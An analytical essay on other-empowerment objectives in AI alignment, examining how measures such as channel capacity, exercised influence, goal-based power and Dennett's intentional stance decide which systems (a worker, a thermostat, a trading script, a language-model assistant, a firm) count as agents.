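# Which systems count as agents when an AI is built to empower others

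## Empowering others and the question of who is counted

Empowerment, in the technical sense, measures how much a system's actions could affect what happens next. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence first used it to give a machine a goal when nobody had set it a task. During the 2010s, some of them began to design systems that score well when somebody else's empowerment increases. Examples include a robot that clears a person's path and, more recently, a coding assistant that writes the boilerplate and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. Much of the appeal is that the designer does not have to specify what people want, since most goals are easier to reach with more options.

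Such an other-empowerment objective still needs a counting rule, which determines whose empowerment goes into the score. An ordinary office has staff, software, heating controls and a company that owns it, all of which affect what happens next. Candidate rules come from the philosophy of mind and from formal work on what an agent is, and they disagree about which of the things in that office count.

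### Measuring empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 in *Empowerment*. They wanted a single quantity that any organism could follow, instead of a separate reward for every situation. They saw sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account as versions of the same thing, because each increases what its holder can do next.

The model splits the world into three variables. The agent acts through an actuator, A, and perceives through a sensor, S. Everything else, including the agent's own body, goes into R, the rest of the system. An action changes R, which affects what the sensor later reads. The path from actuator to sensor is therefore a communication channel in the sense of Shannon's information theory, with the action as the signal sent and the later reading as the signal received.

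Mutual information gives the amount that gets through. It is the number of bits that the reading reveals, on average, about which action the agent took:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The result depends on how often the agent uses each action, and an agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the best case. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's actions to its later sensor reading:

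E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions

For a horizon of n steps, A is the sequence of n actions and S is the reading after the last action.

An agent has four buttons, each of which always lights a different lamp. If it presses them equally often, the sensor reading carries 2 bits of uncertainty, and none remains for anyone who knows which button it pressed. No other way of pressing gives a higher value, so E is 2 bits. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, E falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and if all four do, it falls to zero. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the general result that when every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach, so doubling that number adds one bit. Noise lowers empowerment because the agent can no longer be sure which lamp will light.

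Because the formula takes a maximum, an agent's empowerment doesn't depend on how often it actually takes each action. Suppose the agent presses the first button 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Its actual presses carry about 0.24 bits, but its empowerment is still 2 bits. As Salge and colleagues point out, the calculation assumes a controller that is free to take any action, whatever its policy (the rule that maps what it observes to what it does). This seems right for people, since someone who never uses the back door may still be glad to have one. But the same assumption also applies to a machine that has a single rule and will never depart from it.

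The number also depends on what the sensor reports. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed an agent on an empty grid. In five moves it can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Adding a box that the agent can push raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent now also controls where the box ends up. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, the box adds nothing. Later authors often leave out the sensor and measure the channel from actions to the later state of the world, but they still have to specify which actions belong to whom. The 2005 papers used "agent" for the animal, human or simulated creature whose control they wanted to measure, so they didn't need a test for what counts as an agent, and the formula doesn't provide one.

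### From one's own options to someone else's

In early work, an agent acted to increase its own empowerment. Controllers built this way will balance a pendulum or steady a bicycle without being given a goal, since a fallen pendulum leaves little to control. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, kept the formula but applied it to the human. The robot still chooses its own actions, but it is scored on the capacity of the channel from the human's actuators to the human's sensors.

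In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's way. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk on, so a robot that maximises the person's empowerment moves there without needing any rule about lasers. The incentive appears only when the person is near enough to the beam to pass it. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot has to identify the human in its surroundings and work out what that human can do and perceive. They assume a reliable algorithm for detecting humans, and they leave empowerment among several interacting agents for later work.

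Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mobile robot on a mixture of two rewards, one for reaching its own destination safely and one for the empowerment of the people around it. The number of people was fixed in each episode, and the simulator used five, each an instance of a deterministic collision-avoidance program. These simulated people reached their goals in 9.1 seconds on average, the same as when they could not see the robot. With a strong rival method that lacked the empowerment term, they took 10.7 seconds, but the robot's own trip was 0.3 seconds shorter. In a later test, 30 human participants each steered one of the figures and rated the robot's social behavior.

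*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) involves no humans. It pairs a "leader", which has a goal, with a helper that never learns what the goal is. The helper is scored on the leader's choice, which in its simplest form is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps. In one test, the leader can get to an apple only through a door that stays open while the helper stands on a switch. Across three environments, these helpers did about as well as helpers explicitly trained to cooperate, and sometimes better. Choice is closely related to empowerment. In a deterministic world, the entropy-based version of choice equals empowerment if empowerment is calculated using the leader's actual policy instead of the maximum over policies.

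Even with only two agents, a naive score would have rewarded the helper for widening its own options along with the leader's, because the state of the game includes the helper's position. Franzmeyer and colleagues remove the helper's contribution by conditioning on its actions, which leaves the variety that comes from the leader. This correction works because they know in advance which agent is the leader.

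Language models are the newest setting. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) observe that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence on the finished program. Their method cuts an existing program at a random point and finds the longest continuation that a language model still considers likely. The assistant learns to write that much and then stop, so the programmer takes over when there is a real decision to make. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than the baseline. They accepted about 8% of its suggestions, compared with 6% of the baseline's, and it made roughly 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333.

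The link to the 2005 definition is loose here, because Ellis and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the information carried by what the programmer would actually type, without maximizing over what the programmer could type. The baseline's suggestions were also almost twice as long, so some of the preference may be for brevity. The training data are more relevant to the question of who counts, because the programs that stand in for human work are attempts by another language model, Gemma 3, which also plays the human in the main simulated tests. In those tests, the method raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

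In a more ambitious version of the idea, which has circulated among people who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), a very capable AI would empower humanity as a whole, or even every agent outside itself, perhaps weighting each by the evidence that it is an agent. The argument is that nearly any long-term goal requires survival, resources and freedom of action, so an AI that secures these for others helps them without needing a model of their values. Franzmeyer and colleagues base their method on the same argument, and they concede that it is likely, but not guaranteed, to help. A designer with one robot and one person can specify that person as the one to empower, but an AI meant to empower every agent needs a test for what counts as an agent.

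### The general form

All of these proposals fit one pattern. Let C be the set of systems that the counting rule admits, and E₁, E₂, …, Eₖ their empowerments. The AI then acts so as to raise

Score = F(E₁, E₂, …, Eₖ)

where F, the aggregator, is the formula that turns many empowerments into one number. F might be a plain sum, a weighted sum, or the lowest value in the set. Other measures of power can replace E, and Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose both a different measure and a more elaborate aggregator, but their score too runs over a set of agents.

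Research so far has concentrated on E. In the experiments, C has either one member (the person by the laser, the leader, the programmer) or a handful that the designer placed in the simulator, and the AI does not choose them. That is a sensible way to begin, since the work set out to answer other questions. But a fixed-rule program took the human's place in one case and a language model in another, and the objective could still be calculated. Because the objective does not distinguish a person from a stand-in, the counting rule has to.

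### Five test cases

Five systems make good test cases for any rule about which systems count as agents. We can imagine them all in one building, where a trading company has installed an AI whose objective is to empower others.

| System | What it takes in | What it can do | Where its behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | Speech, email, everything a person perceives | Write, persuade, spend, refuse, resign | A human life |
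| Thermostat | Room temperature | Switch the boiler on or off | A set point and a switch |
| Trading script | Market prices | Place and cancel orders | Fixed rules that a programmer wrote; it never learns |
| Language-model assistant | Messages, documents, results from tools | Write text, run software, send requests | Training on large amounts of text, then on feedback |
| Firm | Reports, accounts, the observations of its staff | Hire, sign contracts, sue, buy other firms | The decisions of its members, under its own rules and the law |

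Any acceptable rule must count the worker as an agent. Most people would want to exclude the thermostat, which philosophers have long used as an example of a system that can just barely be described as having a goal. The script is included because it can have a lot of influence without being sophisticated. It may move more money in a minute than the worker earns in a year, using rules that fit on a page. There is no agreed answer for the assistant, so it can't be used to test a rule. The firm raises a separate problem because the worker is part of it, and a rule that counts both as agents may count the same influence twice.

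### Two kinds of mistake

A game that Salge and Polani discuss shows how an AI's behavior depends on whose empowerment is counted. A computer-controlled companion and a human player face two enemies, and the companion's score combines its own empowerment with the player's. The companion first gets itself out of danger, while the player takes a minor hit, and only then kills the enemy that threatens the player. It saves itself first because its own empowerment is part of the score. Salge and Polani defend this choice on the grounds that a player may well prefer to lose one life point and keep a companion. The enemies' empowerment is not counted, so the score does not fall when they die and their empowerment drops to zero.

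Wrongly including a system diverts help from others because control is limited. Salge and Polani note that if one agent has full control of a shared variable, another has none. Suppose the AI in the trading company can grant one more set of permissions. They would double the worker's options, a gain of 1 bit, or multiply the orders the trading script could place by eight, a gain of 3 bits. If both are in C and F is a sum, the script gets the permissions, even though it will keep applying the same rules. Its owner may profit, but that gain is already counted in the owner's empowerment. The result is worse if F is the minimum. A thermostat that can only switch a boiler on and off would stay at the bottom of the ranking indefinitely, so the AI would keep directing its help to the thermostat.

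Wrongly excluding a system removes its protection and harms that system alone, and how bad this is depends on what was excluded. Tools do not need to be on the list. Excluding the thermostat does almost no harm, because the score still reflects its usefulness indirectly. The worker can set the temperature, so breaking the thermostat lowers the worker's empowerment. Salge and Polani similarly conjecture that a robot which maximised human empowerment over a long enough horizon would keep itself in repair for the humans' sake.

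When a designer is unsure about one system among many clear cases, the designer should include it, since diluted help is better than none. This reasoning fails when the doubtful systems are numerous, as software is, because including enough of them can leave each person with very little of the AI's attention. There is also no agreement on whether the mistake with the assistant or the firm would be to include it or to leave it out. The office worker is an easier case, because a rule that left the worker out would lead the AI to preserve the worker's options only as far as they were useful to someone who counted, as it would the thermostat's.

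## Why a channel of influence is not enough

The simplest rule counts any system that has actuators, sensors and nonzero channel capacity between them. The AI must estimate the empowerment of everything it counts anyway, so the rule adds only a check that the estimate is above zero, and the same formula covers bodies, machines and software. The office worker could hardly fail this test. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) comes close to this rule. It uses nonzero capacity to test whether a system makes a difference to the world, but it calls the system an agent only if the system can also keep itself going and holds together as a stable object. Without such extra conditions, the rule admits a great many systems.

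### A thermostat's empowerment

Suppose that the thermostat in the trading company's office can switch the boiler on or off once in each time step, and that its sensor reads higher if the boiler ran. Two actions lead to two distinguishable readings, so the thermostat has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose that a faulty relay makes the heater do the opposite of the signal 10% of the time. Capacity is highest when the two signals are equally frequent, and it comes to

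E = 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

where H(0.1) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event that has a 10% chance of happening. The fault would have to strike half the time before the figure fell to zero.

Over seven steps, the thermostat could send 2⁷ = 128 different sequences of "on" and "off". If the room loses no heat, the final temperature depends only on the number of "on" steps, which ranges from 0 to 7. A sensor that can distinguish these eight temperatures gives the thermostat log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. A cruder sensor, which registers only whether the room is above or below the set point, would limit it to at most 1 bit. Temperature is continuous, so somebody has to decide how finely to divide it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment at a stated resolution, which keeps the number finite.

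These figures compare well with those of systems that most people would find more agent-like. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, simulate an agent with explicit beliefs and preferences in a small maze. It can go left or right, or first visit a cue that reveals which side has cheese and which has an electric shock. Once it goes left or right, it is stuck there. At the start, it cannot distinguish the consequences of left and right, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. After visiting the cue, it has log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, which is the most that three actions allow. Wilson and colleagues treat zero bits as no agency, the maximum as high agency and anything between as intermediate. On that scale, a thermostat with a working relay has high agency, because its 1 bit is the most that two actions allow.

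The thermostat scores so well because the calculation leaves out its switching rule. Salge and colleagues explain that the channel has to be causal, which means finding out what the sensor reads when somebody sets the actuator from outside. A technician who disconnected the thermostat and worked the boiler by hand would measure the same channel. The seven-step figure is odder still, since it is calculated for a sequence fixed in advance and carried out without checking the sensor, and responding to the sensor is all that a thermostat does.

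The trading script's rule likewise has no effect on its empowerment. Suppose the script can place 200 distinct orders, and its only rule is to place the same one every morning. If the exchange records each order correctly, the script's empowerment is log₂ 200, about 7.6 bits. A human trader at the same terminal, who reads the news and changes her mind, also has 7.6 bits. An AI that raised the empowerment of both would gain as much by giving the script more possible orders as by giving the trader more.

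### Possible and exercised influence

Wilson and colleagues call a system's capacity its potential empowerment. Its actual empowerment is what remains after its goals and preferences narrow its choices. A rule that used actual empowerment to decide which systems count as agents would seem to exclude the script.

One way to give the script zero capacity is to shorten its list of actions. The script will only ever place one order, so perhaps it has one action rather than 200. A system with a single action has no capacity at any horizon, as Tsiokos confirms in a small simulated world that keeps changing but that its occupant cannot steer. But if we count only the actions a system's rule allows, a thermostat also has just one action at any given temperature, and a person with a firm intention is in much the same position. The formula requires a list of actions but doesn't specify how to choose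 them.

A wrong list can even show influence where there is none. In another of Tsiokos's simulations, a clock determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. A modeller who mislabels the clock signal as the agent's action will calculate 1 bit of influence, when the correct answer is 0. In the office, the same mistake would mean attributing the effects of a timer in the basement to a disconnected thermostat on the wall.

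It is also possible to leave the list alone and drop the maximum. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to raise a human's "effective empowerment". For one moment in time this is

I(A; S⁺ | s)

where s is the current state, S⁺ is a state at some randomly chosen later time, and the action A comes from the human's actual policy. The full objective adds up these terms over time and gives later ones less weight. Myers and colleagues chose it partly for convenience, because an assistant can observe how people do behave but has no samples of every way they might. The method asks very little of the human. There only has to be something in the environment that qualifies as the human's action.

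Exercised influence gives the right answer for the two simple machines. Once the temperature is known, the thermostat's action carries no further information, so it scores 0. The script that repeats its order also scores 0. Unfortunately, so does anyone whose goals leave them only one choice. Wilson and colleagues give an example of Polani's, in which a footballer with the ball has great potential influence over where it goes next, but in front of an open goal the wish to score leaves only one option. The agent in their maze, if it loves cheese, always goes to the cue and then to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is 0 throughout. An office worker who would never take a bribe has no exercised influence over whether a bribe changes hands.

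A thermostat that ignored the temperature and flipped a coin would score a full bit. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated world with two states and two actions. In a search over a fine grid of policies, the one with the most exercised empowerment was random. It took each action half the time in one state, and split them one third to two thirds in the other. A purely reactive policy, which always took one action in the first state and the other action in the second, had 0 bits.

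This does not make effective empowerment a bad training signal for an assistant whose human has already been identified. The assistant does not know what the human wants, and the human's actions vary across the many things they might want. Myers and colleagues' main theoretical result depends on this variation, since it assumes that the human pursues, imperfectly, a reward drawn at random from a very broad range. But when exercised influence is used to decide which systems count as agents, it favors unpredictable systems, including broken machines, which can be as unpredictable as a person.

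### Influence in both directions

Nothing the coin-flipping thermostat senses affects what it does. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of influence as plasticity, the information that flows from a system's observations to its later actions. It is empowerment with the direction reversed. They prove that plasticity is zero for a system that always does the same thing, and for one whose actions depend only on how much time has passed. Requiring plasticity would therefore rule out the script with one order and a timer that runs the boiler from six to nine every morning. They speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, and leave the full analysis for later work.

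Whether a working thermostat passes the test depends on which kind of empowerment the test requires. The thermostat's readings affect its switching, so it has plasticity. If empowerment means capacity, it has that too and counts as an agent. If empowerment means exercised influence, it fails, as would Lucas and Precup's reactive policy, which had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. But the cheese-lover also fails this version of the test, for the same reason.

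The version of the test that counts a thermostat as an agent must also count the room it heats. In Abel and colleagues' mathematics, an agent turns observations into actions, an environment turns actions into observations, and nothing else distinguishes them. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The heater warms the room and the room's temperature moves the sensor, so the room meets the same conditions as the thermostat. An AI that applied this test would have to count an office with a thermostat as an agent, along with the people in it.

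Writers who don't want to count a thermostat as an agent tend to add a condition on what happens inside the system. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) grants that a thermostat senses the effect of its own switching and that its set point is a minimal kind of mandate. But the thermostat still falls below the paper's minimum for an agent, because it only compares the temperature with the set point and doesn't assess what matters. That may well be right, but measuring a channel of influence could not establish it.

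### Measuring power by goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object to channel capacity because it has no clear connection with the ability to attain goals. Their alternative begins with a set of possible goals. A goal g is simply a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained. The system's capability for goal g in state s is

C(g, s) = 1, if s is one of the states in g

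C(g, s) = 0, if s is a final state outside g

C(g, s) = γ × (the expected value of C(g, s′)), in every other state

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. C is therefore the probability that the system attains g, reduced for delay. Everything turns on how the expected value is calculated. It uses a model of what the system would do if g were its goal, together with models of how everybody else, including the AI, will act. Individual power then combines the capabilities for all the goals:

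I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

The sum runs over every possible goal, whether or not the system currently has it. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from several conditions. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change the result, and a person's power in two unconnected situations must add up. The exponent ζ must exceed 1 because they want reliable control to count for more than unreliable control. Suppose one person chooses between two certain outcomes, and another chooses between two coin tosses that have four different outcomes in all. Channel capacity is 1 bit for both. With ζ = 2, the first person's sum is 2 × 1² = 2, which gives 1 bit, and the second person's is 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives 0 bits.

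The simplest case has one step, k possible outcomes, one goal for each outcome and no discounting. With ζ = 2, a perfect chooser attains whichever goal it has, so every C is 1 and I = log₂ k. A system stuck on one outcome has one C of 1 and the rest 0, so I = log₂ 1 = 0. If the outcome is uniformly random regardless of the goal, every C is 1/k, the sum of their squares is k × (1/k)² = 1/k, and I = −log₂ k. The following table applies all three measures to a panel with four buttons that each light their own lamp.

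| How the system presses | Capacity | Exercised influence | Individual power I |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button that suits its goal | 2 bits | 0 to 2 bits, depending on how much its goals vary | 2 bits |
| Always the first button | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A random button, whatever its goal | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |

Only I separates all three. Heitzig and Potham remark that channel capacity corresponds, in a sense, to a fully rational actor. The table supports this, because capacity is calculated as if every system on the panel chose perfectly.

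The negative value depends on a simplification, however. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one possible goal, and the exercise drops this condition. If we restore it by adding the goal of being in the starting state, which the system has already attained, each sum grows by 1. The chooser then has log₂ 5 bits (about 2.3), the stuck system has 1 bit, and the random one has log₂ 1.25 bits (about 0.3). The order is the same, but a rule that counted every system with I above zero as an agent would now include all of them. A designer using I as a test would have to choose a threshold that suited the set of goals.

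The measure is quite useful for people, who choose neither perfectly nor at random. Suppose a person is about twenty times as likely to pick the right option as any given wrong one. I is then greatest with about 19 options, at 2.4 bits. With 100 options it drops to 1.5 bits, because the person so often picks a wrong one, while capacity climbs to 6.6 bits. An AI that maximised capacity would keep adding options long after they had stopped being useful.

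In return, I needs the model of how behaviour depends on goals, which Heitzig and Potham take as given. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, builds this model from two parts. Some of the time the person follows habits and social norms, and the rest of the time they pick actions that tend to serve the goal, with a set amount of error. This is a reasonable start for people, since they take on new goals all the time and change what they do to match.

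It is unclear what the model of a thermostat should contain. Suppose its dial has eleven settings, from 15 to 25 degrees, and each possible goal is one of those temperatures. One modeller might assume that a thermostat with the goal of 23 degrees has its dial set to 23. The thermostat then attains every goal, and its power is log₂ 11, about 3.5 bits. Another modeller might assume that the dial stays at 20 whichever goal the thermostat is given, so it attains only one of the eleven goals and has 0 bits. The formula works with either model. A modeller who writes down what a system would do to pursue each goal has already decided that it can have goals and act on them, which is what the counting rule was supposed to determine.

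This means that the measure I can't replace a rule for deciding which systems count, but it is not an objection to how Heitzig and Potham use the measure. They apply it only to humans, then use an aggregator, P, to combine the humans' values of I. They mention "the identification of who counts as human" as a problem likely to arise in very large settings.

### The five cases

| System | Nonzero capacity | Exercised influence | Individual power I |
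|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | Counts | Counts only where the worker's choice is still uncertain | Counts |
| Thermostat | Counts | Does not count | Depends on whether its dial setting is its goal |
| Trading script | Counts | Does not count | About the same as a stuck system, unless the modeller gives it goals |
| Language-model assistant | Counts | Counts while its output is partly random | Depends on whether its instructions are its goals |
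| Firm | Counts | Counts where its decisions are still uncertain | Depends on whether the firm or its members have the goals |

Everything on the list passes the capacity rule by a wide margin. An assistant that writes one word, from a vocabulary of 50,000, into a file it can read back has a capacity of almost 16 bits. The firm passes because it can sign contracts and read its own accounts, although each signature is also the act of the employee who signs.

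Researchers already estimate the assistant's exercised influence. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures the mutual information between the model's actions and what follows, averaged over the states the model encounters. The policy in that calculation depends on both the prompt and the model, so the same model can have a different score in every deployment. If the assistant always chose its most likely next word, and the state included everything it had read, its score would be 0, however capable it was.

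Individual power may be no better suited to the assistant, even though the assistant's behaviour is easy to model. The modeller can give it each goal as an instruction and see what it does, and a good assistant would score very high. Turning the thermostat's dial and seeing what happens is the same experiment, and in both cases the result may only show how well the system serves the person who sets the goal. The trading script has no dial, so the modeller would have to invent one.

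## The intentional stance as a test

A modeller can write down a goal for a thermostat, a script or even a stone, so a system isn't an agent just because someone can write down a goal for it. The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, proposed asking instead whether the goal helps predict what the system will do. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He compared this stance with two other ways of predicting, using a chess-playing computer as the example.

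From the physical stance, we predict the computer's next move from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the computer has far too many parts. In practice, people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when the machine isn't plugged in. From the design stance, we assume that every component works as designed, so anyone with the program can find the move by following its instructions. From the intentional stance, we ask what a player who wanted to win and had the computer's information would do. By 1971, the best programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did best to treat the machine like an intelligent human.

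Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense as long as its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". If we used this criterion to decide which systems count as agents, it would admit any system that we predict better by treating it as an agent.

The word "better" matters because a predictor who is free to choose the beliefs and desires can make the stance fit almost anything. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which we could credit with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and a strong desire to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew it would and chose the belief and desire to match, so we learn nothing new from the stance.

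*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three more of Dennett's examples. If we interpret a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case. We can describe it as reacting ("if the room is colder than the set point, start heating") or as having a goal ("keep the room near the set point"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. The paper's game-playing computer is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network picks good moves from the position on the board without searching ahead, so it is entirely reactive. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence. A system can therefore be an agent on this test without planning anything.

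### Useful to whom?

How useful the intentional stance is depends on who uses it. An engineer who understands thermostats gains nothing by asking what they want, while someone with no mechanical aptitude may gain a good deal. In 1971 Dennett accepted this, and held that whether something is an intentional system depends on who is predicting it and by what method. This is awkward for a rule that uses the stance to decide which systems count as agents, because the office worker's empowerment could drop out of an AI's score when the AI found another way to predict her, even though she hadn't changed.

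The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict people particle by particle. They would see us as engineers see thermostats, so from their point of view we would apparently have no beliefs. Dennett replied in 1981 that whether to take the intentional stance is a free choice, but how well it works is an objective fact. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They could predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords, yet they would miss something real if they didn't notice that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have affected the market in the same way.

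Dennett then has the Martian compete with a human to predict what happens next. A woman answers the telephone. From what she says, her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up some wine. The human overhears this and predicts that a car will stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after calculating every near-collision on the way, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

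In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says more exactly what the Martians miss. Sending a picture of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the dots form alternating black and white bars with nine dots wrong, a sender can describe the bars and list the exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing the exceptions takes about 90 bits, and the whole message is far shorter than 900 bits. Dennett says a pattern exists in some data if there is a description more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

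Dennett's most useful illustration comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly from the physical stance by applying the rule. But the rule also permits enormous arrangements of cells that work as general-purpose computers, and one of these could play chess against itself. A spectator who knew the physics completely could still recognise the game and predict the next move in their head, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

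I find this a convincing answer to Nozick, but it makes the test much more lenient.

A thermostat's behaviour also has a pattern that doesn't depend on who is looking, and Dennett says that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world. The lectern was excluded by a comparison with what the predictor already knew, and using that comparison makes the test depend on the predictor again. Requiring only that some interpretation exists excludes even less, since *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs.

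Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a way to make the test stricter. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensations. Saying "it is looking for food" identifies what all these episodes have in common, which a physiological description would not. A thermostat has only one way of keeping a room warm, so a mechanical description already covers every case that the goal would group together.

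### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They record what a system observes, x, and what it does, y, and compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a system that pursues a goal. Nobody knows in advance which rule or which goal to consider, so each side gets a mixture, which is a weighted average over many candidates:

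M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x)

In the first line, d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce the recorded actions, and w_d is the weight the observer gives d beforehand. In the second, u is a possible goal, w_u is its weight, and π_u(y | x) is the probability that a system pursuing u would produce those actions. Inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

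The goal-seekers may make mistakes. At each step, one of them takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, so the prior cancels and Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x))

One experiment applied this test to a triangle that moves up, down, left and right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter decides where it goes. A device can react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules, before allowing for random errors. An agent has just four possible goals, one for each balloon.

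The table gives the negative log likelihood, −ln M, for each mixture. Lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| A roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
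| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents can't switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The random path is the easiest to work by hand, because its two figures are so close:

P(agent) = e^(−144.11) / (e^(−141.64) + e^(−144.11)) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.47)) ≈ 1 / (1 + 11.8) ≈ 0.08

The formula therefore gives the triangle a 92% probability of being a device, but this doesn't mean that anyone has found a mechanism. Recording one of four equally likely moves takes ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, so listing 100 moves takes 138.6 nats, and both mixtures need slightly more. In Dennett's terms there is no pattern of either kind, but the formula has to divide the probability between the only two explanations it includes. For the 25 moves of running in circles, by contrast, the device mixture needs only 18.01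 nats, compared with 34.7 for listing them.

A system doesn't have to behave perfectly to be judged an agent. On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds in favour of an agent are about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct path. The odds are higher because there was more behaviour to judge, and enough of it tended towards the balloon.

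The result for switching depends on whether the observer allows an agent to change goals. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, half of the path looks like a string of mistakes and the device mixture fits much better. Orseau and colleagues' switching model allows a change of goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so a change is unlikely but carries only a small penalty. With four goals, a switch at step 50 adds about 5.3 to the agent's figure, but the model lowers the figure by nearly 62 over the whole path.

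### What the observer brings to the test

The result depends just as much on which goals the test considers. A prisoner who paces round a cell, or a guard who checks every wall of a building, might produce the same paths as the triangles classed as devices, and so might be classed as a device too, because their goals are not among the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues note that one could say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", but they prefer the simple rule of turning at a wall. The prisoner is a worrying case for an AI meant to empower others, because people with very few options have few ways to show what they want. The people who most need help may therefore produce the least evidence that they are agents.

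The opposite mistake is just as easy to construct. Suppose four long corridors meet at a crossing, with a balloon at the end of each, and a ball that is already moving east rolls into the eastern one. Every step is the best possible move towards the eastern balloon and a bad move towards the other three. After n steps, while the cell ahead is still empty, Orseau and colleagues' formulas come to

M_g = ¼ × 1/(n + 1) + ¾ × (1/3)ⁿ/(n + 1)

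M_d = 6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

The probability that the ball is an agent is 50% after one step, 70% after five, 87% after ten and 95% after twenty. If the eastern balloon had been in another corridor, the probability after twenty steps would be almost zero, even though the ball would have rolled exactly the same way.

The ball passes because the two mixtures start with different assumptions. The agent mixture assumes that a system has one goal and mostly acts on it. The device mixture starts with every set of probabilities for the four moves equally plausible, so it takes a while to assign a high probability to the ball continuing to roll. If we instead assume that each device has one usual response to each situation and departs from it with probability ε, just as an agent departs from its best action, M_d becomes identical to M_g, and the probability stays at 50% however far the ball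 rolls.

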